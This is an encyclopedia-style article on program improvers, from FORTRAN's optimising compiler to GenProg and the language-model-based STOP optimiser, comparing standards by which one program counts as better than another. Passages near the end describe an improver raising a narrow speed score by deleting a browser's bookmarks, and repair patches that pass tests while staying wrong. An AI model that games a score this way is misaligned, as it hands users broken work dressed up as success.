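# Program improvers: functions from programs to better programs, and their use in self-improvement

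## What a program improver is

A program improver is a computer program that takes another program as input and returns a version meant to be better, such as one that is faster, smaller, or free of a particular fault. Programmers have relied on improvers since the 1950s, mostly optimising compilers, which translate human-written code into efficient machine instructions. Automatic bug fixers are also program improvers, as are coding agents, which use a language model to edit software on request. Since an improver is itself a program, it can be given its own code as input, and much of the writing on the subject is about what happens when it is.

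### Programs as data

People write programs as text, called source code, so a program that can read text can read source code. On IBM's 704 computer in 1957, a programmer typed each statement of a program onto a punched card and put the deck into the same card reader that took in ordinary data. The FORTRAN translator, developed at IBM in a project led by John Backus, read the deck and could punch out a new one with the equivalent instructions in the machine's own code. The translator was thus a program whose input and output were both programs. It was also large; Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, put its size at about 25,000 instructions.

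Theorists go further and replace the text with a number. One way is to list every possible text in order of length, alphabetically within each length, remove those that are not valid programs, and number the rest 0, 1, 2 and so on. Every program then has exactly one number, and a computer can convert either into the other. With an alphabet of a hundred symbols, a program of only twenty characters could have a number about forty digits long. Nobody stores software this way, but the numbering is useful because the mathematical theory of computation deals with functions on whole numbers. Once programs are numbers, the theory covers programs that work on programs.

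*Ten Years of Speedup* (van Emde Boas, 1975), a survey of results on how fast programs can be made, defines a program transformation as a total recursive function on the indices of programs. An index is a program's number. "Recursive" means that some program can compute the function, and "total" means that the function gives an answer for every index. A transformation σ turns the program with number *i* into the program with number σ(*i*).

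One simple transformation turns any program into one that does the same work and then adds 1 to the answer. A computer can do this by copying the old program and adding a line at the end. It never has to run the old program, so it produces the new one even if the old one would run forever. Van Emde Boas similarly specifies each transformation by writing down what the new program should do on an input *x*, in terms of *x* and the old program's number *i*. He relies on a standard theorem to show that the new program's number can be computed from *i*.

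Adding 1 to every answer improves nothing, but the definition of a transformation does not require improvement. The function that returns every program unchanged is also a transformation, as is the one that replaces every program with one that prints zero. Obfuscation is an example from real software. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classes it as modification without improvement. A programmer or virus writer has the code rewritten so that people or detection software cannot easily recognise it, while the underlying algorithm stays the same. The definition also includes no standard by which σ(*i*) counts as better than *i*.

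### The parts of an improver

An improver starts from an old program, such as a literal translation of a formula into machine instructions. *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber et al., 1957) introduces the FORTRAN language with a formula for one root of a quadratic equation: (−(B/2) + √((B/2)² − AC)) / A. A literal translation of this formula would compute B/2 twice and call a general routine for powers to get the square.

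A program improver also needs a goal, which states what would count as better. Here the goal is to obtain the same root in less time. The proposer is the part that suggests a change. In the FORTRAN translator, it was a routine that examined each formula for subexpressions that occur more than once. The acceptance rule is the condition that a proposed change must meet before it replaces the old program. Reusing a value that the program has just computed cannot alter the answer, so compiler writers can settle acceptance for such changes in advance, when they decide which changes the proposer may make. The last part is the new program, which divides B by 2 once, keeps the result and squares it with a multiplication.

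A goal usually covers every input the program will ever receive, while an acceptance rule covers only what somebody has found a way to check. The two are easy to confuse because both concern what makes the new program good. They coincide in the quadratic example, but not for most software.

A definition with most of these parts in it comes from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, who built an improver around a language model and then had it work on its own code. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that takes a text and produces another in reply. They write:

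*s′ = I(u, s, L)*, ideally with *u(s′) ≫ u(s)*

- *s* is the old program, which they call a solution. Formally it is any finite string of characters; in their applications it is source code.
- *u* is the utility, and it holds the goal. It has two components: a function that gives any solution a numerical score, and a piece of text that describes the function. In one of their tasks the score is a program's average accuracy on twenty instances of a puzzle, under a short time limit.
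- *L* is the language model. The improver can send it a text and receive a text back, and has no access to its workings. The same question can bring different answers on different occasions.
- *I* is the improver, an ordinary program that decides what to ask *L* and what to do with the replies.
- *s′* is the new program, and the sign ≫ means "much greater than".

The utility needs its second component, the description, because a language model takes text as input. If the improver could only run the scoring function, *L* would have no information about what earns a high score or how much computing time is allowed. Zelikman and colleagues mostly used the function's own source code as the description. When they replaced it with plain English, the model produced substantial improvements less often.

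The word "ideally" is needed because nothing in the equation guarantees that *s′* scores higher than *s*, and Zelikman and colleagues list among the limitations of their method that any attempt may make things worse. An improver in their sense is therefore a program with a certain purpose, and how well it serves that purpose can be measured separately. If *u*, *L* and any random choices the model makes are fixed, *I* becomes a function from program texts to program texts, and if it always finishes, it is a transformation in van Emde Boas's sense. The utility adds a standard for what counts as better, which the older definition lacks.

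The equation has no symbols for the proposer and the acceptance rule because both are part of *I*. The simplest improver in the paper asks *L* for several revised versions of *s*, scores each one with *u*, and returns the version with the highest score. Its proposer is the language model together with the wording of the request, and its acceptance rule is to choose the highest-scoring version. If *s* is not among the candidates, this rule can return a program worse than *s*.

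### Compilers, bug fixers and coding agents

An optimising compiler has no *L*, and the user sets its goal with a switch. According to *Optimization Levels*, part of the documentation for the widely used free compiler GCC, turning optimisation on makes the compiler try to produce faster or smaller code, but compilation takes longer and the program may be harder to debug. One setting favours small size, and another allows only changes that do not interfere with debugging. The compiler does not usually time the old and new programs to check whether the new one is faster. Its rule for accepting a new program is that it must do what the language standard prescribes for the old one. Users can relax this rule with the setting -Ofast, which enables optimisations that are not valid for all programs that follow the standard, and so risks different results in return for speed.

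A bug fixer takes a program with a known fault and tries to remove the fault without changing anything else. It automates a routine that programmers know well. Backus and colleagues describe a programmer who wrote a job in 47 FORTRAN statements, ran it, and found the output wrong. He traced the error to one statement, rewrote it and compiled the program again, and the new results were correct. The programmer was the proposer, and his inspection of the output was the acceptance rule. An automatic fixer generates the edits itself and commonly checks them with a test suite, which runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The usual acceptance rule is that the edited program passes every test, including at least one that the old program failed. A test suite covers a limited number of inputs, so an edit can pass every test and still be wrong.

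Coding agents are the most general of the three. A scaffold is the code around a language model that prompts it, gives it tools and uses its answers. A coding agent is a language model with a scaffold that lets it read, edit and run code. In a typical cycle, the model names a file to open, and the scaffold adds the file's contents to the next prompt. The model then replies with an edit, and the scaffold applies it, runs the program and reports the outcome. The old program may be a single file or a large body of software. The goal is often a request in ordinary language, such as a description of a fault or a missing feature, and may not come with a score. Depending on the setting, the acceptance rule may be a test suite, the approval of a person who reads the change, or both.

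People compare coding agents using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring the results. Unlike a test suite, which checks one program, a benchmark for coding agents measures how well an agent does across many programs, so it can serve as *u* when the program being improved is the agent's own scaffold.

A compiler's proposer chooses from a set of changes that its developers already trust, but a language model can propose any text, including nonsense, so the quality of the result depends much more on the acceptance rule.

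### Where the idea came from

Compilers made program improvement practical, though many programmers had not expected it. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, recalls that in 1954 they were convinced that no machine could do efficient programming. They had reason to be, since earlier "automatic programming" systems slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten. That slowdown had been acceptable because the machines already spent most of their time on slow subroutines for arithmetic. The 704 did that arithmetic in hardware, about ten times faster, which made inefficient code more noticeable. The FORTRAN team believed that if their compiler's output ran only half as fast as hand-written code, programmers might well refuse to use the system.

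IBM wanted to save money. Backus estimated that programming and debugging made up as much as three quarters of the cost of running a computer, and the share was bound to grow as machines became cheaper. In 1957, Backus and colleagues said they aimed to have the 704 "code problems for itself" and produce programs as good as those of human coders, without the errors. The project took two and a half years and 18 man-years of work. Much of the effort went into stages that improved a program already in machine form. For example, one part of the translator wrote code for an imaginary machine with many index registers (small stores for keeping track of positions in a list), and a later part reworked that code for the 704's three.

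A decade later optimisation had become a subject of its own. Frances Allen, also at IBM, wrote "Program Optimization", which circulated inside the company in April 1966 and appeared in expanded form in 1969. The IEEE Computer Society credits the paper with laying the basis for the systematic analysis and transformation of programs. Allen and her colleague John Cocke then catalogued the changes a compiler can make. They wrote that the basic purpose of these changes is to shorten execution time, with some attention to the space a program needs.

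None of this work was about machines that improve themselves, although the means were available early. Backus mentions that in 1954 Corrado Böhm described a compiler written in its own language, and such a compiler can take its own text as input.

By 1959, the British mathematician I. J. Good had proposed a version of the idea that self-improvement might run away, according to the timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012). His famous statement of it is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), where he imagines a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". In this argument, Good assumes the ability to design something better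 and does not explain how a machine would tell a better design from a worse one.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, came closer to describing an improver. In September 1966, he wrote that a program could improve itself substantially only if it had at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solved problems and "some ability to recognize an improvement when it found one" (reprinted in Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966*). In the terms used above, the program would need a proposer that can work on its own code and an acceptance rule. Minsky saw no reason in principle why a machine could not have both, but he thought the programs of 1966 were not quite smart enough and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves.

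## What it means for one program to be better than another

Minsky asked in 1966 for a program that can recognise an improvement, and such a program needs a standard for what counts as one. Computer science has four, and the same change can be an improvement by one standard but not by another. The new program may give the same outputs as the old one while using fewer resources. It may refine the old one, which roughly means keeping all its results and perhaps handling more inputs. It may meet a given specification on more inputs, which is called relative correctness. Or it may score higher on a utility function.

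### A loop and its replacements

One example is a program that takes a whole number *n*, starts a total at 0, adds 1, 2, 3 and so on up to *n*, and returns the total. Its numbers are signed 32-bit integers, which run from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. An improver proposes replacing the loop with the formula *n*(*n*+1)/2, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one halving however large *n* is.

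For *n* = 100, both programs return 5,050. For *n* = −3, the loop has nothing to add and returns 0, but the formula gives (−3)(−2)/2 = 3. The formula can also fail on large inputs because it multiplies before it halves. From *n* = 46,341, the product is too big for a signed 32-bit integer, although the sum itself fits up to *n* = 65,535. On most machines the product wraps round to a negative number, so for *n* = 46,341 the formula returns −1,073,716,337 instead of 1,073,767,311.

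One of *n* and *n*+1 is always even, and halving that one before multiplying removes the overflow. This is the halved formula in the table. The guarded formula adds an initial test that returns 0 if *n* is below 1.

| Input *n* | Loop | Plain formula | Halved formula | Guarded formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 and below | 0 | not 0 | not 0 | 0 |
| −1 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 to 46,340 | the sum | the sum | the sum | the sum |
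| 46,341 to 65,535 | the sum | wrong | the sum | the sum |
| 65,536 and above | sum does not fit | sum does not fit | sum does not fit | sum does not fit |

Real compilers make this kind of replacement. *When compilers surprise you* (Godbolt, 2025) describes a function that adds up the whole numbers below a given value *v*. Clang replaces the loop with a check that *v* is positive and arithmetic that simplifies to *v*(*v*−1)/2. It multiplies in 64-bit registers, where the product fits. GCC keeps a loop but adds two numbers on each pass.

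### The same outputs at a lower cost

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output on every input. By the strictest of the four standards, *q* is better than *p* if the two are equivalent, *q* uses no more resources than *p* on any input, and *q* uses fewer on at least one. If *q* is better than *p* and *r* is better than *q*, then *r* is better than *p*. But many pairs of programs can't be ranked, either because their outputs differ on some input or because each uses fewer resources than the other on some inputs. No general method can establish equivalence for every pair of equivalent programs.

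Most code is part of a larger program, and the computer scientist David Sands gave a definition in the 1990s that allows for this. Lancelot, Manzonetto and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Improvement*, state it roughly as follows. A piece of code *u* improves a piece of code *t* if

*for every context C and every number k: if C⟨t⟩ finishes in k steps, then C⟨u⟩ finishes in k or fewer.*

A context is a program with a hole in it, and *C*⟨*t*⟩ is the complete program with *t* in the hole. Although the definition is only about whether programs finish, it also rules out different outputs. For example, one context stops if the value in the hole is 6 and runs forever otherwise. If *t* gives 6 and *u* gives 7, this context finishes with *t* but not with *u*, so *u* does not improve *t*.

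*Positive Supercompilation for a Higher-Order Call-By-Value Language* (2010) lists several laws for this relation, including that an improvement of an improvement also improves the original program, and that improving one piece improves any program that contains it. An optimiser can therefore work through a large program piece by piece. The relation can also compare programs by resources other than time. According to *Story of Your Lazy Function's Life* (2024), Gustavsson and Sands used the theory to study memory in 2001. Lancelot and colleagues object that counting every step is often too fine-grained, because it distinguishes expressions such as 2 + 3 and 5, which are the same program at different stages of evaluation. They count only the steps in which a piece of code interacts with its context. They compare this to a client and a server, where communication is the bottleneck and local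 work is comparatively fast.

By this standard, the plain formula is not better than the loop, however much time it saves, because the two give different results at −3. The guarded formula matches the loop up to 65,535. Above that, whether it counts as better depends on the programming language. C leaves the result of signed overflow undefined, so a C compiler may choose any replacement that agrees with the loop on the smaller inputs. Ada requires the program to report an error on overflow. *GNAT, overflow checking and constant folding of loops*, a post on an Ada forum, shows the GNAT compiler keeping a loop that sums only a hundred terms, with an overflow check on every pass.

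If integers wrap round, the loop and the guarded formula agree on every input except the largest, 2,147,483,647. On that input, the guarded formula returns an answer at once, but the loop never ends, because it stops only when its counter exceeds *n* and no signed 32-bit integer is larger. *Why does Iterator::fold sometimes optimize to a closed-form formula*, a thread on a Rust forum, may show the effect of this input. The compiler software that Clang and Rust share replaces a C loop that runs while *i* ≤ *n* with the formula, but doesn't do so for the matching Rust loop. A likely reason is that C lets the compiler assume that overflow never happens, and Rust does not.

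If one program runs forever on a single input and another finishes, whether the two programs differ depends on the definition of difference. AlBlwi, Marsit and colleagues (2024) give several definitions in *Subsumption, Correctness and Relative Correctness*. If only inputs on which both programs finish count, the loop and the guarded formula never differ. If inputs on which just one program finishes also count, they differ on one input.

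### Cheaper on which inputs

Roughgarden (2020), in *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)*, notes that for almost any pair of algorithms, each does better than the other on some inputs. For example, MergeSort, which sorts by splitting a list and merging the sorted parts, takes time proportional to *n* log *n* on a list of *n* items, whether or not the list is already in order. InsertionSort, which puts items one at a time into their places, takes time proportional to *n* if the list is already in order, but to *n*² in general.

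Even the guarded formula may be slower than the loop at *n* = 1, where the loop does one addition and the formula has to multiply. Rejecting the formula for that seems harsh, and one remedy is to require only that the new program be faster on all but finitely many inputs. This relation is still transitive, because two finite sets of exceptions combine into a finite set. The usual notation for running times makes a similar allowance, since a program runs in time O(*n*²) if its time is at most some constant times *n*² for all sufficiently large *n*.

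If *n* can be any whole number, the formula is faster than the loop on all but finitely many inputs. For 32-bit integers, every program meets this condition against every other, because there are only 4,294,967,296 possible inputs. The condition also doesn't rank the two sorting programs, because lists of every length can arrive already in order, which makes infinitely many exceptions.

Averaging over inputs makes any two programs comparable and the ranking transitive, but it requires specifying how often each input occurs. For lists of 1,000 items, suppose that InsertionSort takes 1,000 steps on a list in order and 1,000,000 on any other, and that MergeSort always takes 10,000. InsertionSort then has the lower average only if more than about 99% of the lists arrive in order, which may well be true in some applications.

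Theorists more often compare programs by their performance on the worst input of each size, which favours MergeSort. Roughgarden gives cases where this measure is a poor guide to which program to use. One is linear programming, which means finding the best value of a linear function under linear constraints. The simplex method routinely solves problems with millions of variables, but in 1972 Klee and Minty constructed inputs on which its running time grows exponentially. The ellipsoid method has a far better worst case but is much slower than simplex in practice.

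A program that did the least work on every input, at least up to a constant factor, would settle these disputes. *Tight Better-Than-Worst-Case Bounds for Element Distinctness and Set Intersection* (2025) calls this "almost always provably unattainable". For example, suppose the problem is to decide whether a list contains the same item twice. For every pair of positions, there is a program that compares those two first. If the list has a repeated item, one of these programs finds it in a single comparison, and no single program can match all of them. *Optimal Aggregation Algorithms for Middleware* expresses the same requirement by saying that the program would have to do only about as much work as the shortest proof of the answer requires.

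### Refinement

Equivalence is too strict a condition if the old program fails on some inputs. Khaireddine, Zakharchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Toward a theory of program repair*, treat a specification *R* as a set of pairs (*s*, *s′*), where *s′* is an acceptable output for the input *s*. If an input appears in no pair, the specification requires nothing there. A program's behaviour is a set of pairs too: each input on which it finishes, together with the output. One set of pairs *R′* refines another set *R* if

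- *R′* covers every input that *R* covers, and
- on those inputs, *R′* allows no output that *R* does not allow.

A program is correct if its behaviour refines the specification. One deterministic program refines another if it gives the same output on every input for which the other gives one. It may do anything on the remaining inputs. So if integers wrap round, the guarded formula refines the loop, although the two are not equivalent on the stricter reading. Refinement is transitive and ignores the resources a program uses. It cannot rank two programs that give different outputs for the same input.

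Refinement also preserves outputs that the specification doesn't require. *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements* (Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which the specification requires only that *x* end up as the sum of the initial values of *x* and *y*. One program adds 1 to *x* and subtracts 1 from *y* until *y* is 0. The single instruction *x* = *x* + *y* meets the specification just as well and is simpler, but it does not refine the loop, because it leaves *y* unchanged and the loop leaves *y* at 0.

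### Relative correctness

Ali Mili and several groups of co-authors developed a relation that looks only at what the specification asks for. Their main use for it is judging repairs. Programs typically have about a dozen faults per thousand lines, so Khaireddine and colleagues argue that a repair should not have to make a program correct, only more correct than it was. The inputs on which a program finishes with an acceptable output are its competence domain. *P′* is more correct than *P*, with respect to *R*, if its competence domain includes that of *P*:

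*dom(R ∩ P′) ⊇ dom(R ∩ P)*

Here *R* ∩ *P* contains the pairs that *P* produces and *R* accepts, and *dom* gives the set of their inputs. "More correct" means "at least as correct". The strict form also requires *P′* to be correct on at least one input where *P* is not.

Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues (2018), in *Programming Without Refinement*, rank ten small programs against one specification: given a whole number *s*, return any number from *s*² to *s*³. A program that returns *s* unchanged is right for 0 and 1. A program that always returns 1 is right only for 1, so it is less correct. A third program computes 2*s*³ − 3*s*² + 2, which is right for 1 and 2. It can't be ranked against the program that returns *s*, because each is right for an input the other gets wrong. The programs that return *s*² and *s*³ are both right for every input, though their outputs match only for 0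 and 1. Relative correctness is transitive, but it leaves many pairs unranked, and two different programs can each be at least as correct as the other.

The ranking of the loop and the formulas depends on the specification. Suppose it requires only the sum from 1 to *n*, for *n* from 1 to 65,535. The loop, the halved formula and the guarded formula are correct, and the plain formula is less correct because it fails for *n* above 46,340. If the specification also requires 0 whenever *n* is below 1, the guarded formula is still correct, but the halved formula becomes less correct than the loop.

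But perhaps the user wants the value of *n*(*n*+1)/2 for every *n* where the answer fits, including negative *n*. Only the halved formula is correct for all such *n*, which run from −65,536 to 65,535. The loop returns 0 for −3, which is now a bug. Neither the loop nor the plain formula is better than the other, because only the formula is right at −3 and only the loop is right at 50,000.

Which program is better also depends on which inputs occur. Khaireddine and colleagues define a program's reliability as the probability that it is right on an input drawn from a given distribution. If all values of *n* from 1 to 65,535 are equally likely, the plain formula is right about 71% of the time and the loop is always right. If *n* never exceeds 1,000, both are always right and the formula is usually much faster. A more correct program is at least as reliable under every distribution. However, being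 more reliable under a single distribution does not make a program more correct, since a change can make it right on more of the common inputs but wrong on rare ones it used to handle.

*P′* refines *P* exactly when *P′* is more correct than *P* with respect to every specification. One direction follows from taking the behaviour of *P* as the specification. *P* is then correct wherever it finishes, so *P′* can be more correct only if it gives the same outputs there.

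Two edits can make a program more correct together even when neither does so alone. Khaireddine and colleagues give the example of a program that should add up the entries *a*[1] through *a*[*N*] of a list but instead adds up *a*[0] through *a*[*N*−1]. Its result is right only when *a*[0] equals *a*[*N*]. Correcting just the starting point makes it right only when *a*[*N*] is 0, and correcting just the end point makes it right only when *a*[0] is 0. Either edit alone makes the program wrong on some inputs it used to handle correctly, so neither counts as making it more correct, although the two together make it fully correct. An improver that made one edit at a time, and kept only those that made the program more correct, would never repair it. In a program that should set *a*[1] through *a*[*N*] to zero and leave *a*[0] unchanged, each of the same two edits helps separately.

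The definition has to count running forever as a failure. Under partial correctness, a weaker notion, a program is wrong only if it finishes with an unacceptable output. AlBlwi and colleagues point out that by this measure a program can become more correct by running forever on more inputs. Programs whose output varies from run to run need a further condition. On any input where the old program could give a correct output, Diallo and colleagues allow the new program to give a wrong output only if the old one could have given the same output.

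### Higher utility

Utility scores rank any two programs, and the ranking is transitive: if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. Many repair tools score each candidate this way, by the tests it passes or fails. Khaireddine and colleagues regard this as a flaw, since the score also ranks pairs that relative correctness leaves unranked. For example, the user who wants *n*(*n*+1)/2 for negative numbers too might give one point for each right answer. On ten inputs between −1,000 and −2 and five between 50,000 and 60,000, the plain formula beats the loop by ten points to five. With five inputs from the first range and ten from the second, the loop wins by ten points to five.

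An improver needs a score that covers many tasks. For Zelikman and colleagues, a task is a pair (*u*, *s*) of a utility and a starting program, and tasks come from some distribution. The expected utility of an improver *I* is

*ū(I) = E[ u(I(u, s, L)) ]*

where E stands for the average over tasks, each weighted by how often it occurs. In other words, it is the average score of the programs that *I* returns. Since the full distribution is rarely available, they compute the meta-utility, which is the plain average over a finite collection of tasks, and how far to trust such an estimate is a question of sampling.

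Two improvers can have the same expected utility but behave quite differently. On two equally common tasks, an improver that scores 0.9 and 0.1 has the same average as one that scores 0.5 on both. An average also counts a point on one task the same as a point on another. If utility runs from 0 to 1 on one task and from 0 to 100 on the other, the average depends almost entirely on the second task.

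### Speed against memory and readability

Programmers can often make a program faster by letting it use more memory. The four methods below test whether a number up to one billion is prime. They rely on the fact that every composite number in that range has a divisor between 2 and 31,622.

| Method | Most operations needed | Memory for stored data |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by every number from 2 to 31,622 | 31,621 | none |
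| Divide by 2 and by a stored list of odd numbers | about 15,800 | 63 kilobytes |
| Divide by a stored list of primes | 3,401 | 14 kilobytes |
| Look up the answer in a table, one bit per number | 1 | 125 megabytes |

A program is Pareto-better than another, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if it is at least as good by every measure and better by at least one. The list of primes is Pareto-better than the list of odd numbers because it is both faster and smaller. None of the other three methods is Pareto-better than another. Using fewer resources on every input is also a Pareto comparison, with resource use on each input as a separate measure. So is relative correctness, where the measure for each input is whether the program's output is right or wrong.

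Combining operations and memory into a single score requires deciding how much each counts. Suppose the score deducts one point per operation and *w* points per megabyte. The table scores best if *w* is below about 27, the list of primes from there up to about 2 million, and plain division above that. The choice of *w* therefore determines which program ranks first, but the total score doesn't show this. With *w* = 1, the table scores best even for a device with 100 megabytes free, which is too little memory to run it.

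A weighted score can also rule out a program that somebody needs. Suppose a fifth method uses 20 megabytes and at most 3,000 operations. It beats the list of primes only if *w* is below about 20, and it beats the table only if *w* is above about 29, so no value of *w* puts it first. Yet it is the fastest method that fits on a device with 30 megabytes free.

Readability is harder to measure because it has no agreed unit. Godbolt, who has worked with compilers for more than twenty years, needed several lines of algebra in *When compilers surprise you* to recognise the sum formula in Clang's output. Hard-to-read output does little harm in a compiler, since people still read the source code, but it matters more if an improver rewrites the source code. A Pareto comparison needs only a judgement of which program is clearer, not a number for readability, but readers may disagree about that judgement.

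### Whether "better" is only what the user wants

Whether one program is better than another depends on the specification, the inputs and the weights, so "better" largely means whatever the user wants. Nothing in the loop determines whether 0 or 3 is the right answer for −3, and its author may never have thought about negative numbers, in which case there is no right answer until somebody decides. Even lower resource use is an improvement only if the user wants it. Programmers of small devices sometimes use an empty loop as a timer, and an optimiser that deletes the loop to save time breaks the device.

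Still, once the user has settled on a specification, which program meets it on more inputs does not depend on what the user wants. A user who wants correct sums up to 65,535 and prefers the plain formula is mistaken, because that formula first fails at 46,341. Some comparisons hold whichever specification the user picks. A refinement is at least as correct under all of them, and a Pareto-better program scores higher under any utility that rewards every measure.

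The fewer wishes a comparison relies on, the fewer programs it can rank. An improver that makes only refinements needs no information about its users, but it has to reject *x* = *x* + *y* as a replacement for the loop that happens to leave *y* at 0, even if nobody has ever looked at *y*.

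## How improvement relates to program synthesis and repair

An improver that makes only refinements treats the old program as its specification. Program synthesis starts with a specification and no old program. Program repair falls between the two, because a faulty program is a good guide to what its users want except where it is wrong, and the repairer usually has to locate the faults.

### The three tasks

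| Task | Input | Output | Success condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | a specification | a program | the program meets the specification on every input it covers |
| Repair | a faulty program and evidence of the fault, such as a failing test | a corrected program | the fault is gone and everything that worked still works |
| Improvement | a program and a goal | another program | the new program is better by the chosen standard |

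Repair is a kind of improvement whose success condition is roughly strict relative correctness. Checking this condition on every input is usually infeasible, so most repair tools use failing tests as evidence of the fault and passing tests to represent all the behavior that should stay the same.

Synthesis also counts as improvement if the old program is an empty file. Conversely, making a program faster is a synthesis problem if the specification is "the same outputs as the old program, in less time". Superoptimisers, which search for the fastest equivalent of a short piece of code, work this way.

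Some repair tools contain a synthesiser. Le, Thung and colleagues, in *Overfitting in semantics-based automated program repair*, divide repair tools into two families. Heuristics-based tools search among possible edits and test the results. Semantics-based tools use the test suite and symbolic execution (running the program on symbols instead of particular values) to work out the conditions the faulty code must satisfy. A synthesiser then writes code that satisfies them.

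A coding agent that repairs a program improves that program, but the agent itself may stay the same. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls an agent self-evolving only if it keeps changes to its own components and those changes improve its later work.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

A synthesiser has to find a program that is right on every input, but it can't try every program on every input. One common method is counterexample-guided synthesis, which Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues developed in the 2000s. A generator searches for a program that gives the right output on a short list of inputs. A checker then searches for an input on which that program breaks the specification. If the checker finds one, it adds this counterexample to the list, and the generator searches again.

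Suppose the specification is that, for every whole number *n* from 0 to 1,000, the output must be the sum of the numbers from 1 to *n*. The generator may use only programs of the form

*(an² + bn + c) / 2*

where *a*, *b* and *c* are each 0, 1 or 2. That makes 27 candidates. Division is exact, so half of 1 is 0.5. The generator starts with all three numbers at 0 and changes *c* fastest and *a* slowest. The checker tries *n* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and reports the first failure.

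| Round | Inputs on the list | Candidates that fit | Program tried | First failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 27 | always return 0 | *n* = 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | always return 1 | *n* = 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 0 | 3 | return *n* | *n* = 2 |
| 4 | 1, 0 and 2 | 1 | return *n*(*n*+1)/2 | none |

In round 1 the list is empty, so every candidate fits and the generator takes the first, which always returns 0. That is right for *n* = 0, but for *n* = 1 the output should be 1. Only the six candidates with *a* + *b* + *c* = 2 return 1 there. The first of these has *c* = 2 and always returns 1, so it fails at *n* = 0.

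The output at *n* = 0 is *c*/2, so *c* must be 0. The three remaining candidates return *n*, *n*(*n*+1)/2 and *n*². The generator tries *n*, which is right for 0 and 1 but gives 2 instead of 3 for *n* = 2. Only *n*(*n*+1)/2 is right on all three inputs. The checker runs it on all 1,001 values of *n*, finds no failure, and the process ends.

The generator used only three inputs because each counterexample removed several candidates at once. If the number of candidates is finite, the process always ends, because every counterexample removes at least the program that just failed. It can also end without finding a program. For example, if *a* had to be 0, no candidate would fit the list in round 4, which would show that no program of that form meets the specification. Practical synthesisers often use logical solvers for both parts, because there may be billions of candidates and more inputs than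 anyone could run.

The result is only as reliable as the checker. If we replaced the checker with a test suite containing only *n* = 0 and *n* = 1, the process would stop in round 3 and return *n*. Three of the 27 candidates pass both tests, and two of them are wrong. In program repair, a change that passes the available tests is called a plausible patch, whether or not it is correct.

### Converting between improvers and maximisers

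When programs are judged by a utility instead of a specification, synthesis becomes the task of finding a program with a high score. In an appendix to their paper on STOP, Zelikman and colleagues call a program that does this a maximiser. For a fixed language model *L*, a maximiser *M* takes a utility *u* and returns a program *M*(*u*), while an improver *I* also takes the old program *s*. They show that either can be used in place of the other.

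A maximiser becomes an improver by ignoring the old program:

*I(u, s) = M(u)*

An improver becomes a maximiser if it can get a starting program from somewhere else:

*M(u) = I(u, e(M, u))*

Here *e* is a function that finds the starting program. A user can put a starting program in the written description that comes with the utility *u*. The comments in *M*'s source code, which the computer skips when it runs the program, can also hold one. The function *e* checks the comments first, in case they hold a more recent solution, and otherwise takes the program that came with *u*. For example, if the user wants a faster way to add up the numbers from 1 to *n*, the description can include the loop, *e* extracts it, and *I* works on it as usual.

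Zelikman and colleagues found maximisers easier to analyse mathematically, because a maximiser is defined without a starting program. But they used improvers in their experiments, because a starting program helped in practice.

The conversion doesn't show how hard the task is. An improver that ignores the old program fits the definition, but it has to write everything again. This hardly matters for a function that adds up numbers, but it does for a web browser with millions of lines. A programmer who wants the browser to open faster may need to change only twenty lines, and there are far fewer changes of that size to search through than there are possible browsers.

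The old program also contains much of the unwritten specification. The user who wants the browser to open faster expects the bookmarks to keep working, but the utility function may measure only the opening time. A maximiser could score very highly with a program that opens an empty window. An improver can at least read the bookmark code and leave it unchanged.

However, the condition *u*(*s′*) ≫ *u*(*s*) does not require the new program to keep the old one's behaviour either. If the utility measures only how fast a browser opens, an improver that speeds it up by deleting the bookmarks raises the score. Whether the new program still meets the unwritten part of the specification depends on the proposer, which may tend to make small edits, and on how much of the old behaviour the utility measures.

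One way to preserve a program's existing behavior is to run the old program on many inputs and turn its outputs into tests. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, a 2015 study of repair tools by Smith, Barr and colleagues, mentions this as a possibility in some situations. The method works well for a program that is correct but slow. If the program is faulty, some of the recorded outputs may be wrong, and the tests would then require the new program to reproduce them, so someone still has to say which outputs should change.

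### Genetic improvement and GenProg

Genetic improvement searches among small edits to existing software, usually with methods that imitate evolution. The improver keeps a population of edited versions and gives each a score, called its fitness. It drops many of the low scorers and makes new versions from the rest by combining the edits of two versions or randomly changing one. The goal may be fewer bugs, more speed, or lower use of memory or energy. Some searches look for trade-offs, such as versions that run faster but give slightly less accurate answers.

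Most of these tools edit source code, though some edit machine code directly. They generally run the old and new versions on test inputs and compare their outputs and resource use before accepting the new one. Unlike a compiler writer, the developer of such a tool does not need to know in advance that an edit is safe, so the tool can try edits that no compiler would make.

GenProg, a well-known tool, applies this approach to bugs in C programs. Smith and colleagues describe its search as follows.

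1. GenProg runs the tests and records which parts of the program each one uses. It looks for the fault in code that runs in the failing tests, whether or not passing tests use that code too.
2. It creates a population of random patches. A patch may delete a piece of code or copy in a piece from elsewhere in the same program.
3. It applies each patch, runs the tests and adds up the ones that pass, with some tests counting for more than others. This weighted sum is the patch's fitness.
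4. It picks patches at random, with fitness influencing the choice, then combines and mutates them to form the next population.
5. It stops when a patch passes every test or the time runs out. It then removes edits that a successful patch does not need.

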